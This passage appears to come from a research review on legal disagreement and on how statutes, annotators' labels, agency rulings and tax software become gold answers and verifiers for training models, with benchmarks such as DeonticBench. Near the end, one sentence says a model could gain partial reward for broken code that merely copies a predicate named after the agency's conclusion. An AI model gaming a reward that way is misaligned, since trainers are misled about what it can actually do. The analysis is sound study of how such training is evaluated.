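Much of this range depends on what counts as one offence. The question hardly arises when a police officer takes a reading with a speed gun, stops the car and writes a ticket. But a sensor keeps recording, so the programmer has to decide whether consecutive readings above the limit are one offence or many. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Bittner*, where it had to decide whether to count violations by report or by account.

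Some of the students' answers would be much harder to defend than either side's position in *Bittner*. If every reading above the limit produces a ticket, ten minutes of speeding would produce 600 tickets with a sensor that takes one reading a second and 1,200 with a sensor that takes two. It is hard to imagine a lawyer arguing that the number of offences depends on the sensor's settings. A program that issued no tickets might reflect the tolerance that police often show, but that tolerance has more to do with how the speed limit is enforced than with what it means.

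The overall range is also a poor measure of how much programmers differ when they receive the same instructions, because some of it may come from differences between the instructions. But every program used the same speeds and limits, so the disagreement can't have come from the facts.

The same four researchers later defended some of this looseness. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that governments should preserve inefficiency and indeterminacy in automated enforcement because both are valuable. On that view, even an encoding that followed the letter of the law perfectly could lose something, because it would leave no room for judgement about when to enforce the law.

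### Computer scientists with and without a lawyer

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether legal code improves when the programming team includes someone with legal training. They recruited 19 computer scientists and six law students through a large US public university. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web page that uses a debtor's answers to questions to predict how the law applies. The teams could look up anything on the internet.

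Bankruptcy can release people from many of their debts, but the excerpt listed some that survive it. These include debts for fraud, child support and alimony, and certain educational debts unless repaying them would impose an "undue hardship". The design was well suited to separating mistakes from choices, because courts all agree that each debt has to be considered separately but disagree about what undue hardship means.

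Escher and colleagues tested the settled part with invented debtors who owed several kinds of debt. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One participant admitted that this didn't seem right, "but that seems like what it's saying". Other teams ended the questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user would never learn about possible relief from a student loan.

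The law students generally understood the rule, but the programs often did not reflect it. The students wrote outlines and flowcharts for their partners that left out debtors with more than one kind of debt, or did not make clear where the questions should stop. The programmers then treated these documents as the specification. In half the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the finished tool.

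Most federal circuits judge undue hardship by the *Brunner* test, which requires a debtor to show that repayment would prevent even a "minimal" standard of living, that this situation is likely to last, and that he or she has made good-faith efforts to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. None of the nine teams without a law student noticed that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. Participants in three of these trials had come across *Brunner* in their research but did not use it.

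All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity. One told users to consult a lawyer, and the other five made the test stricter than the courts do. Three of the five used only *Brunner*, and two blended it with the rival test, a combination with no precedent. Many of the law students also replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line because they wanted something a computer could check. Yet courts have cancelled the loans of many debtors who were not in poverty. One team asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have allowed debtors enough for a little recreation, such as television or a pet.

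These changes all disadvantaged the debtor. Because the law students believed that code needs clear limits, they seem to have written a harsher rule than any of them would have found in the cases. If a trainer used such a tool as a verifier, a model would lose reward for recognising a hardship that a judge might well accept.

The computer scientists were nevertheless confident in their tools. Sixteen of the 19 would have put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks without legal training use it to decide cases. Of the six law students, four accepted the website use and none accepted the court use. The computer scientists had spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law, compared with about 31 minutes for the law students, and they tended to regard any distortion as a bug that testing would find. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law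 at length with their partners refused to let their tools decide cases, but two people are too few to show that the conversations changed their minds.

This confidence matters for training because a coder who doesn't notice an ambiguity can't mark the gold answer as doubtful. Someone building a training set from the nine tools made without a lawyer would not have learned from them that appeals courts disagreed about undue hardship.

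### Telling mistakes from real alternatives

When coders differ, at least one of them has usually made a choice or a mistake, and counting the differences doesn't show which. Ambiguous grammar alone can produce many versions. Burdon and colleagues mention an analysis by Allen and Saxon that found 48 interpretations, of varying strength, of a two-sentence provision. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, since 13 of the 15 bankruptcy tools failed on the settled part of the law.

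A better experiment would compare what the programs do by running every encoding on the same facts, including incomplete ones, and ignoring differences that never change a result. Researchers would then show the coders each other's results and let them revise their work. A disagreement that is easily resolved this way was probably a mistake. One of the bankruptcy teams did this informally. One computer scientist thought the rules on different debts depended on each other, but the other found a consumer law organisation's explanation, and they agreed on the correct structure.

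Lawyers who had not written any of the code would examine the differences that remained. For each result, they would have to name a legal source that supports it and say where and when that source applied. Several differences from these studies can be sorted this way:

| Difference in the code | Changes a result? | Legal support | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B" as one rule or two | No | None needed | Programming style |
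| No hardship exception for student loans | Yes | None, since the text contains one | Mistake |
| Poverty line as the limit for hardship | Yes | Contrary to many court decisions | Mistake |
| *Brunner* or all the circumstances | Yes | Appeals courts on each side | Real alternative |
| "Tangible parameters" for a target market | Yes | The regulator's guide | Arguable |

The classification of *Brunner* holds only for a program that gives one answer for the whole country, because precedent requires *Brunner* for a debtor in Texas.

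By this standard, the experiments produced many mistakes but surprisingly few real alternative readings of the law. At most three of the bankruptcy tools used a single test that courts apply, and they all used the same one. Nobody coded the lenient test by itself, even though it was binding law in two circuits.

Better coders would presumably make fewer mistakes, but these experiments can't show how many of the differences between coders' versions would remain. Three research assistants are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long experience of legal software. Nobody in these studies asked several experienced lawyers to code the same contested provision separately, with access to the case law, and then compared their code on the same facts. Studies in which legal experts label the same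 cases come closer, although the experts write no code.

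## What expert disagreement shows about which legal questions are contested

If qualified lawyers label the same case independently and reach different answers, the legal question may be contested. Researchers can count such disagreements, and judges who sit together record theirs in their votes. But people also disagree because they misread a passage, lack a fact or prefer a different outcome, and a simple count doesn't distinguish between these causes.

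### Counting disagreement

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, looked for articles of the French Civil Code that courts had applied without naming them. They paired short passages from trial court judgments with articles and asked whether the court was applying that article's rule. Two of the researchers, both trained in French civil law, acted as *annotators* (people who label data) and separately labelled all 1,015 pairs. One was stricter than the other about what counts as applying a rule:

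| | Lenient annotator: yes | Lenient annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator: yes | 425 | 83 |
| Strict annotator: no | 256 | 251 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs with matching labels, here (425 + 251) / 1,015, or 66.6%. This overstates how well the two agreed, because people who guess also match some of the time. A coefficient called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that. The strict annotator answered yes for 50.0% of the pairs and the lenient one for 67.1%. If they had scattered those answers at random, both would have said yes on about 33.6% of the pairs and no on 16.4%, so they would have agreed on 50.0% by chance. Kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

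$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.666 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} \approx 0.33$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two lawyers had a kappa of 0.33, so they disagreed a good deal. But in 256 of their 339 disagreements, the lenient annotator said yes and the strict one said no. They may have differed mainly on one general point, how much a court has to do before it has "applied" an article. Kappa can't show whether they had one general disagreement like this or 339 separate ones.

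Judges' votes are another measure of disagreement. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) collects them from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's Chambers have seven judges and decide by majority. The judges split on only about 7% of the 17,604 pairs of a case and a Convention article, and a single judge dissented in roughly 60% of the split Chamber votes.

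A 6–1 vote suggests less doubt than a 4–3 vote, so Xu and colleagues measured the split with *entropy*. If *p* is the share of judges who voted for a violation, the formula is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result is 0 for a unanimous vote, about 0.59 for 6–1 and 0.99 for 4–3.

Judges have the case file and the legal arguments, so their votes should contain fewer mistakes than an annotator's labels. But they vote only on the outcome. Two judges can find a violation for different reasons, and a judge with doubts can still join the majority. Judges can therefore disagree about the law even when they vote 7–0, and the low rate of split votes may understate how often they did.

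### What a single gold answer leaves out

A third legally trained researcher chose the gold answers for the 339 disputed French pairs and said no in 314 of them. The published percentages imply that this adjudicator said no in 240 of the 256 cases where only the lenient annotator had said yes, and in 74 of the 83 where only the strict annotator had. The gold answers for a third of the benchmark therefore come from someone stricter than either of the two annotators. A model that always gave the lenient annotator's answer would match the gold answer on about 27% of the disputed pairs.

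The choice of labels can reverse a ranking of models. Floro and colleagues also put the question to general language models without training them on the task, and scored the same answers against each set of labels:

| Model | Answered yes | Accuracy against the gold answers | Against the strict annotator | Against the lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22% | 65% | 59% | 47% |
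| Gemma-2-27B | 94% | 49% | 54% | 69% |

Neither LLaMA nor Gemma is good at the task, and their scores mostly reflect how readily each one answers yes. A reward based on these labels would still favour LLaMA's answers or Gemma's depending on which lawyer supplied the labels.

With judges' votes, a rule can produce the label, but someone still has to choose the rule. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tried nine ways of labelling Strasbourg cases about the right to a fair trial. Here is how five of them would treat three possible votes in a Chamber:

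| Labelling rule | 7–0 for a violation | 4–3 for a violation | 6–1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| Average the votes | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Violation if any judge finds one | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| No violation if any judge finds none | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Keep only unanimous cases | Violation | Left out | Left out |

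Labels usually follow the majority, so a 4–3 case looks the same as a 7–0 case in the training data. Averaging the votes preserves the size of the split, and a trainer could build a reward from that average, but it still leaves out the dissenters' reasons.

Steging and Zbiegień trained the same type of model on each set of labels. For one Chamber case, the predicted probability of a violation ranged from 0.02, after training only on unanimous cases, to 0.93, after training with the rule that one judge's vote is enough. Some of this range may be noise, because most of the models did little better than chance on the 34 cases from the *Grand Chamber*, the 17-judge panel that is the court's highest authority. Steging and Zbiegień offer the result as an illustration and don't claim to have found the best rule.

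Many legal data sets don't preserve enough information to reconstruct a disagreement. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) cites a 2023 review by Braun, which found that many studies of legal text use a single annotator or never report agreement. That project's arbiter had to pick one of the labels the annotators had proposed, but the researchers also published every annotator's label, so readers can check the arbiter's choices. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, tells annotators to discuss routine disagreements and refer disputes over core concepts to the project lead or an expert. The team records the core-concept disputes in a file of difficult issues.

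Agreement can also rise because researchers train the annotators. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), annotators classified how judges reasoned about statutes. The team discussed the paragraphs that caused the most disagreement, revised its instructions, and excluded everything it had labelled before agreement reached a decent level. This makes the labels more consistent, but the later agreement partly measures how well the annotators learned the instructions. Similarly, the Australian copyright coders' programs had much more in common after the coders agreed on a vocabulary.

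Other researchers remove contested questions before testing a model. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested whether models can tell how a later court treated a precedent, for example by criticising it or refusing to follow it. Following an earlier expert study, they excluded citations on which reasonable experts might disagree. Of the 239 citations that remained, 46 had more than one acceptable label, and a model could match any of them. This allows for differences in wording, since "criticised" and "questioned" can both fairly describe one passage, but the test still contains none of the citations that the expert considered open to dispute.

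### How models do on disputed cases

Floro and colleagues then asked whether models make more errors where the lawyers had disagreed. They trained nine *classifiers*, programs that here answer yes or no, and combined four of them into a tenth. They focused on *false positives*, cases where the program answers yes and the gold answer is no.

The combined classifier made 21 such errors on the 251 negative pairs the annotators agreed on, and 45 on the 314 negative pairs they disputed. Floro and colleagues compared the two rates with an *odds ratio*. The odds of an error are the number of errors divided by the number of correct answers, so they were 21/230 for the agreed pairs and 45/269 for the disputed pairs, a ratio of 1.83. For the nine individual classifiers, the ratio ranged from 1.28 to 2.91, and for seven of them it was too large to attribute to chance. Neither the length of the texts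 nor the words they shared explained the difference.

The odds ratios are better evidence than the abstract's claim that two-thirds of the false positives fell on the disputed third of cases. A false positive can occur only where the gold answer is no, and 56% of the pairs with that answer are disputed, so about that share of false positives would fall on disputed pairs even if dispute had no effect. The false positives on disputed pairs may also not all be errors, because one of the two lawyers had said yes too. With a pass/fail reward, a model would get 0 for agreeing with that lawyer.

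The study's other main finding concerns *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right by a given standard. Floro and colleagues grouped the classifiers' predictions by probability and compared the probabilities in each group with the share of gold answers that were yes. For the combined classifier, the average gap was 0.15 on agreed pairs and 0.30 on disputed ones. Among pairs it rated 70% to 80% likely to be a yes, the gold answer was yes for 94% of the agreed pairs but only 12% of the disputed ones.

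These figures look like evidence that the classifiers are overconfident about hard cases, but the adjudicator's strictness could produce much the same pattern. Consider a program that ignores the text and gives every pair a 44% chance of being a yes, which is the overall share. Its calibration error would be 0.19 on the agreed pairs, where 63% of the gold answers are yes, and 0.37 on the disputed pairs, where 7% are. That is the same ratio of about two to one, from a program that knows nothing about law. The classifiers certainly gave little warning of a dispute, since the combined one rated 48 of the 339 disputed pairs at least 70% likely. But a more lenient adjudicator would have made the same predictions look better. (None of these classifiers went through RLVR, so the figures don't show what such training does to a model's confidence.)

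The benchmark is also harder than ordinary legal work. Floro and colleagues kept only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had marked yes, so that the negatives would be cases a strong model had gotten wrong. The lawyers' 33% rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how often French lawyers disagree in general.

### When models answer "hard to say"

The French annotators had an "I don't know" option, but the language models had to answer yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave both people and models an "Unknown/Hard to Say" option. They took 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent, and had three legally trained annotators answer fourteen questions about each of the 220 opinions. One question was whether the opinion interprets law by its text or by its purpose.

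On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more annotators, was 0.474. Agreement on individual questions ranged from about 51%, on whether the law should treat everyone identically or correct for disadvantage, to 81%. Zheng and colleagues considered the task partly subjective and kept all three labels for every question.

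They could therefore compare the models' answers on questions where the annotators agreed (3–0), split 2–1, or gave three different answers (1–1–1). Every model they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often at 2–1 than at 3–0, and more often still at 1–1–1. Most of the models also chose it more readily than people did. When they differed from an individual annotator, it was most often because they answered "hard to say" and the annotator picked a side.

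This is encouraging because it suggests that models can respond to the same difficulties as lawyers when the answer format lets them. But there were only three options, so a 1–1–1 split means that one annotator also chose "hard to say". People may also choose that answer because an opinion doesn't address the question. An opinion about a tax form may not mention whether the meaning of the Constitution changes over time, and an annotator who answers "unknown" for that reason has not found a legal dispute. The models and the annotators evidently found the same opinions hard to classify, but a model that can recognize such opinions may still be unable to tell a user that two appeals courts read a statute differently.

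### Outcomes that nobody can know

Sometimes the label is in doubt even when every annotator agrees about what the record contains. Steging and Zbiegień call this *label indeterminacy*. It arises when a decision has affected the outcome and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. For instance, nobody learns whether a defendant who was refused bail would have returned for trial, or how a court would have ruled on a case that settled.

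Most Chamber judgments of the European Court of Human Rights become final without going to the Grand Chamber. They are binding, but the Grand Chamber might have decided some of them differently, so a programmer who wants to predict the Grand Chamber's decisions has no certain label for these cases. Leaving them out causes selection bias, because the cases that reach the Grand Chamber are not a random sample.

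Steging and Zbiegień distinguish label indeterminacy from *legal indeterminacy*, the view that legal rules often don't lead to a single answer. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a taxpayer in 2022 settled a dispute over foreign account reports by paying a separate penalty for each account. If every statute has a single best meaning, as Chief Justice Roberts holds, the law already had an answer, but the settlement record shows only what the taxpayer agreed to pay. The Supreme Court's ruling for Bittner gives his case a definite final label, but the five-to-four vote shows that the question was hard.

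Legal research can help a trainer with a disputed reading by identifying the courts that have adopted each side. More research into the settlement won't reveal the missing judgment, so the accurate label for that case is "unknown".

### Why people disagree

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) sorts the causes of disagreement between annotators into two broad groups. The first group comes from the material and includes genuine ambiguity, flaws in the writing and the context annotators received. The second comes from the annotators themselves, who may have different values, change their minds over time or make mistakes. A scheme described in *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) instead classes ambiguity as noise, along with sloppy work and missing information. That may suit some kinds of data, but treating ambiguity in a statute as noise would discard the disagreements that matter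 most here.

In one French pair, the passage begins "She denies" and describes a litigant's view of when someone gives up a legal defence. The strict annotator, unusually, was the one who said yes, which looks like a slip because the court was only reporting an argument. In another pair, a court held that a copy of a credit offer was only partial written proof, a concept from article 1361. The lenient annotator thought the court was applying the article, while the other two held that consumer credit has its own rules of proof. The adjudicator classified 18% of the disputed pairs as legal disagreements of this kind, about where one set of rules ends and another begins.

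A larger group, 43% of the disputed pairs, lay on the boundary between fact and law. The adjudicator held that these passages only stated facts or the parties' claims. Floro and colleagues connect them with Hart's penumbra. In a clear case a court can simply say that the rule applies, but in a borderline one it has to examine the facts in detail, and its deciding sentence reads like a finding of fact. One court wrote, for example, that nobody had shown a garage to be permanently without electricity, so its owner wasn't justified in refusing all performance of a contract. This could be read as a finding about electricity or as an application of article 1219, which allows such a refusal only if the other side's breach is serious enough. The strict annotator said the passage did not apply the article, and the other two said it did.

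The explanation is plausible, but Floro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the disputed pairs are ambiguous. Their annotators were also deciding what a court had done, not what the Civil Code means. Two lawyers can agree about what article 1219 means and still disagree about whether a particular sentence applies it. So few of the 339 disputes may involve a contested question in the sense used here.

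The Strasbourg votes raise a similar difficulty. Xu and colleagues conclude from statistical tests that the judges disagree mainly because of the social and political context of the cases. The Convention's drafters used flexible language so that judges could take national differences into account. A split vote may therefore reflect different views about a country or a vulnerable applicant, and a coder could not reduce those views to two readings of a phrase.

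Policy preferences can affect how people read even a short text. In *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) note that a judge who calls a statute ambiguous may mean that she is personally unsure what it means, or that she believes ordinary readers would disagree about it. Disagreement can exist without personal doubt, since nine judges who are each certain of the meaning can still divide five to four. Farnsworth and colleagues developed a survey on how people judge ambiguity and argue that the distinction has large practical consequences.

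A follow-up, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. One question came from a case about a man who offered to trade his gun for cocaine. A federal statute lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug crime, and the students had to decide whether offering it in trade counted as use. They first gave the outcome they would prefer as policy, regardless of the text, and then interpreted the text, setting that preference aside.

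The students' readings still tended to match their preferences, and so did their predictions of what a court would do. The connection was weaker when they were asked how ordinary readers of English would understand the statute, but asking about the drafters' intent did not weaken it in the same way. First-semester students are not experienced tax lawyers, and the influence may run in the other direction, if a student who finds the text clear comes to prefer the result it gives. Still, the finding suggests that anyone collecting legal labels could easily improve them by asking annotators how ordinary readers would understand the words. This would work less well for a term like "limited partner", because most ordinary readers have no view about what it means.

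Bryan Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, objects more simply that disagreement alone doesn't establish ambiguity. Courts usually say a provision is ambiguous if it allows more than one *reasonable* interpretation. Counting annotators can't show whether the minority's interpretation is reasonable; someone has to examine the reasons for it, as with the differences between coders' programs. A split among annotators is best used to choose which questions to examine this way.

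### When agreement comes from a shared source

Agreement can mislead too, especially between language models that learned from similar material. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US appeals court rulings in which one of three judges had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments and change the names, so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three leading models of the time each question 20 times, using the settings expected to give the most consistent answers.

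A model counted as unstable on a question if it didn't pick the same winner all 20 times. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. These models are now out of date, and comparable figures for current ones don't seem to be available, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

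A model's consistent answer is a poor sign that the law is settled. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three models on 500 questions on which judges had disagreed, and Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 20 times out of 20 on 447 of them. The questions that drew inconsistent answers mostly varied by model. All three models were inconsistent on only 24 questions, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. The study didn't include unanimous rulings for comparison, so it can't show whether models are less consistent when judges disagree.

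The models' answers matched each other much more often than they matched the courts' decisions. GPT-4o picked the winning party 54% of the time and Claude 3.5 53%. If their errors had been unrelated, their answers would have matched on about half of the questions, but they matched on 79%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may explain this, or that o1's summaries may have tilted the questions towards one side. Either way, a second model's answer adds less evidence than another lawyer's independent opinion would.

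Agreement can also come from memory. Zheng and colleagues gave current models the facts of Supreme Court cases, without information about the judge, and asked how the main legal question should be decided. The answers matched the Court's in 91% of cases on average, although every case had a dissent. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall of the Court's decision. Such a model would look well informed on a test of decided cases, but it would have no decision to recall for a partner in Florida whose appeals court has yet to rule.

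## Whose reading today's legal training data and verifiers reward

A coder who needs a gold answer for an open question usually takes it from an existing source. In the data sets and verifiers researchers have published so far, these sources include statutes the researchers edited themselves, an agency's rulings on appeals against its own decisions, free tax software, exam answer keys and ordinary court judgments. Most of these sources cannot settle a disputed reading for anyone else.

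### Tax law edited to have one answer

SARA covers nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code, on tax rates, filing status, taxable income, deductions, exemptions, dependants, the unemployment tax on employers, and who counts as married. Holzenberger and colleagues first edited the text to be unambiguous, and the gold answers follow their reading of it. This leaves little to dispute in the rules, but the questions can still be read in more than one way.

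In an example that Dou and colleagues reproduce, Alice is a widow with a son and an income of $236,422 in 2017. She paid six farm workers $5,012 each. The question is how much tax she has to pay, and the gold answer is $68,844, which includes about $1,804 for the 6% unemployment tax she owes as an employer. Someone who took "tax" to mean income tax would answer about $67,040 and score 0. The edited sections use the bracket thresholds printed in the Code, but the real thresholds rise with inflation, so a real widow in Alice's position would have owed less.

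DeonticBench, by Dou and colleagues, reuses these cases but has the model write both the rules and the facts in Prolog each time. The original SARA came with the statutes already encoded. Two of SARA's three makers, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, also worked on DeonticBench, so the same small group's choices shaped both.

### How DeonticBench keeps or drops a question

Only 376 of DeonticBench's 6,232 tasks come from SARA. Another 300 require working out an airline passenger's baggage fees, 242 are immigration appeals, and the remaining 5,314 are yes/no questions about eviction law in US states.

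The baggage tasks show how a program can build in an interpretation without stating it. In one task, Linda flies business class with four heavy bags, two of which travel free. The reference program tries every pair of free bags and returns the lowest total, $1,166. If the first two bags on her list travelled free instead, the program's fee tables would give $1,236. The program applies the policy in the passenger's favour, so a model that answered $1,236 would fail.

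One eviction question is whether Michigan eviction cases are first heard in municipal court. The gold answer is yes. But one of the two statutes supplied with the question allows cases to start in municipal court only in districts where the district court is not operating. A careful lawyer would probably answer "in some places". The abridged program that Dou and colleagues print includes the municipal courts' jurisdiction but omits this condition.

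OpenAI's o3 model wrote the reference programs. Dou and colleagues kept a program only if it ran without warnings and printed the gold answer. If a program failed, o3 tried once more, given its earlier code and the error output. After a second failure, they discarded the question.

This rule removes many broken programs, but it checks only the final output. A program that answered a yes/no question at random would match the gold answer half the time and, with two attempts, would pass 75% of the time. Human experts did check a sample of the programs, including whether the code covered every relevant legal condition.

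The rule is also most likely to remove questions where o3's reading of the law differs from that of whoever supplied the gold answer. Suppose o3 reaches the gold answer 90% of the time on a clear question and 20% of the time on a disputed one. If its two attempts are independent, the rule keeps 99% of the clear questions and only 36% of the disputed ones. These rates are hypothetical, but the rule keeps fewer questions whenever o3 reaches the gold answer less often. A disputed question that remains has a program supporting the gold answer, and the finished data doesn't show that o3 first gave a different answer. More than a fifth of the original 6,853 eviction questions are missing from DeonticBench, and the rule may account for much of the loss.

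For a smaller set of hard questions, Dou and colleagues ran three leading models twice each on every task and kept the tasks that had at least one failure. Reviewers then removed noisy or ambiguous cases. Demir and Canbaz did much the same with disputed precedents. This is reasonable for a test, since it is unfair to mark a model wrong on a question without a right answer, but it means a score on the hard set is very weak evidence of how a model handles contested questions.

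Some doubtful gold answers may have survived the review. Dou and colleagues examined the hard eviction questions that three models failed on every attempt, and attributed more than 93% of the errors to the model applying the wrong rule. They judged this by comparing the model's program with the reference program. When three strong models never reach the gold answer, a housing lawyer could usefully check that answer too.

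### Immigration appeals labelled by the agency

Dou and colleagues built the set of 242 immigration appeals from scratch. The gold answers come from the Administrative Appeals Office (AAO), which is part of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) and mostly reviews that agency's decisions. The AAO works independently of the field offices and considers each case afresh, but it applies USCIS's policies and legal interpretations.

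These are *non-precedent* decisions, which apply existing law and policy to one case and create no binding rule. In Kelsen's terms, each is an authentic interpretation for one applicant. Once a decision becomes a gold answer, a model learns it as the right result for anyone with similar facts, including people whose cases a federal court might decide differently.

The agency also shapes what the model reads. Each task includes the AAO's statement of the relevant law, almost word for word. GPT-5-mini extracted the facts from the part of the decision where the AAO explains its reasoning, and people revised the result. A fact that the AAO thought irrelevant may therefore never reach the model, even if a court would have considered it relevant. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure partly determines the line between fact and legal analysis, and they suggest using several annotators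 and resolving their disagreements.

They also counted *remands* as accepted appeals. In a remand, the AAO sends the case back, typically because evidence is missing or the first office made a procedural error. The applicant has won the appeal but may still be refused. Under the prompt for writing programs, however, a program should print "Accepted" only if a condition called `eligibility_met` is true. For a remanded case, a program can therefore match the gold answer only by marking the applicant as eligible, which the AAO has not decided.

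The example that Dou and colleagues print concerns a *delivery bond*, a promise to bring a foreign national to immigration officers on request, backed by money. The person who posted the bond did not produce the foreign national. On appeal, he or she argued that the government's notice to appear was invalid because it gave no time or place for the hearing, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Pereira v. Sessions* (2018). The AAO dismissed the appeal. In outline, the reference program contains these rules:

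```
the defence fails if:
    the notice lacked a time or place, and
    the bond poster cites Pereira, and
    the bond poster says the notice was invalid

the violation is substantial if:
    the foreign national was not produced, and
    the defence fails
```

In o3's program, the *Pereira* argument fails because the bond poster raised it. If the bond poster had never mentioned *Pereira*, the program would not find a substantial violation, though it would still dismiss the appeal because it separately requires the foreign national to be produced. The AAO may well be right about the law, since *Pereira* was about how to count a person's time in the country. But o3's program restates the outcome in code without explaining why the defence fails, and it passed the filter because it printed "Dismissed".

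That matters for training because Dou and colleagues' reward gives partial credit for using the same predicates as the reference program. One predicate in this reference program is named, in effect, "the defect in the notice is not a defence". A model could earn a little credit for code that doesn't work but includes a predicate named for the agency's conclusion.

To allow for changes in the law, Dou and colleagues write a decision as *D*<sub>t</sub> = *E*<sub>t</sub>(*F*, *R*<sub>t</sub>), where *F* is the facts, *R*<sub>t</sub> the rules in force at time *t*, and *E*<sub>t</sub> the way the office applies them. They used only cases from 2022 to 2025 so that the rules would stay roughly the same. The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in the middle of that period, and 188 of the 242 cases date from 2024. The ruling changed how courts review an agency's interpretations, but the labels come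 only from the AAO, so they can't reflect that change.

### What training on these answers achieved

Dou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the reference programs. They then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The preferred output was the reference program, and the rejected one was an attempt by the untrained model. The model received rewards from the verifier only after these two stages, when they trained it with Dr. GRPO.

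These are the scores on the hard questions when the prompt included worked examples:

| Task | Untrained | After imitation | After imitation, DPO and Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, amount of tax | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Airline fees | 15.9 | 53.5 | 60.4 |
| SARA, yes/no | 29.1 | 41.6 | 54.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 10.3 | 35.0 | 46.4 |
| Eviction law | 35.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others give *macro-F1*, a score out of 100 that weights the model's performance on each of the two labels equally.

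Imitation produced most of the gain on airline fees, immigration and eviction law, but the uncertainty is large. The final immigration score, for example, rests on 28 cases and has a 95% interval from about 28 to 64. When the model answered the yes/no tax questions directly, without writing code, its score fell from 62.8 before training to 59.2 after all three steps. These results are weak evidence that the verifier's reward taught the model much law. The model had also learned from the reference programs twice before the verifier scored anything, so the experiment can't show how the reward alone affects a model's reading of the law.

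DeonticBench uses *abstentions* to mean programs that don't run and direct answers that the scoring script can't parse. On yes/no tasks, Dou and colleagues score an abstention as if the model had given the wrong label. A response that explained a conflict between courts and gave neither label would be scored the same way as a program that crashed. Dou and colleagues suggest that a model could pass uncertain cases to a stronger one, but they leave developing a confidence signal to future work.

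### IRS instructions as the authority

In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) start from tax forms, which consist of boxes, which they call cells, with official instructions for filling in each one. Their system uses a language model to write one small function per cell in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The resulting code covers 26 federal and state forms in more than 10,000 lines.

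They treat the instructions as the authoritative source because the tax agencies wrote them for ordinary taxpayers and because the instructions need less interpretation than statutes. They acknowledge that the instructions carry less legal authority. The difference hardly matters for most cells, such as those that add two lines. But where the law is in dispute, the program encodes the agency's view, and that view can change. For example, the IRS's instructions long defined a limited partner in a way that the IRS and the Tax Court later rejected.

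Many disputes never reach the program's calculations, because 1,021 of the 1,847 cells are inputs. For example, one of the 26 forms is Schedule SE, which is for self-employment tax. By the time a partner's profit is entered there, someone has already decided whether the partner is exempt, and the program calculates correctly from that decision.

*Law and Order* describes a repair loop. Han and colleagues run the functions on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compare every cell. If a cell differs, the language model receives the instruction for that cell and rewrites the function, for up to 20 rounds. This is not reinforcement learning, because the model's parameters never change. But a trainer could easily use the same comparison as a verifier, so its errors are worth studying.

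The loop also makes the OpenTaxSolver author's reading of the instructions decisive, although the instructions are the official source. It stops early only when every cell matches OpenTaxSolver's return. If the author had misread an instruction, the system would keep rejecting correct code until the model reproduced the misreading or ran out of rounds.

Han and colleagues then tested the finished programs on returns from TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 cases written by certified public accountants and not used in the repairs. For tax year 2025, OpenAI's GPT-6 got 66% of returns entirely right when it filled them in directly using web search, while the programs it wrote and repaired got 100% entirely right.

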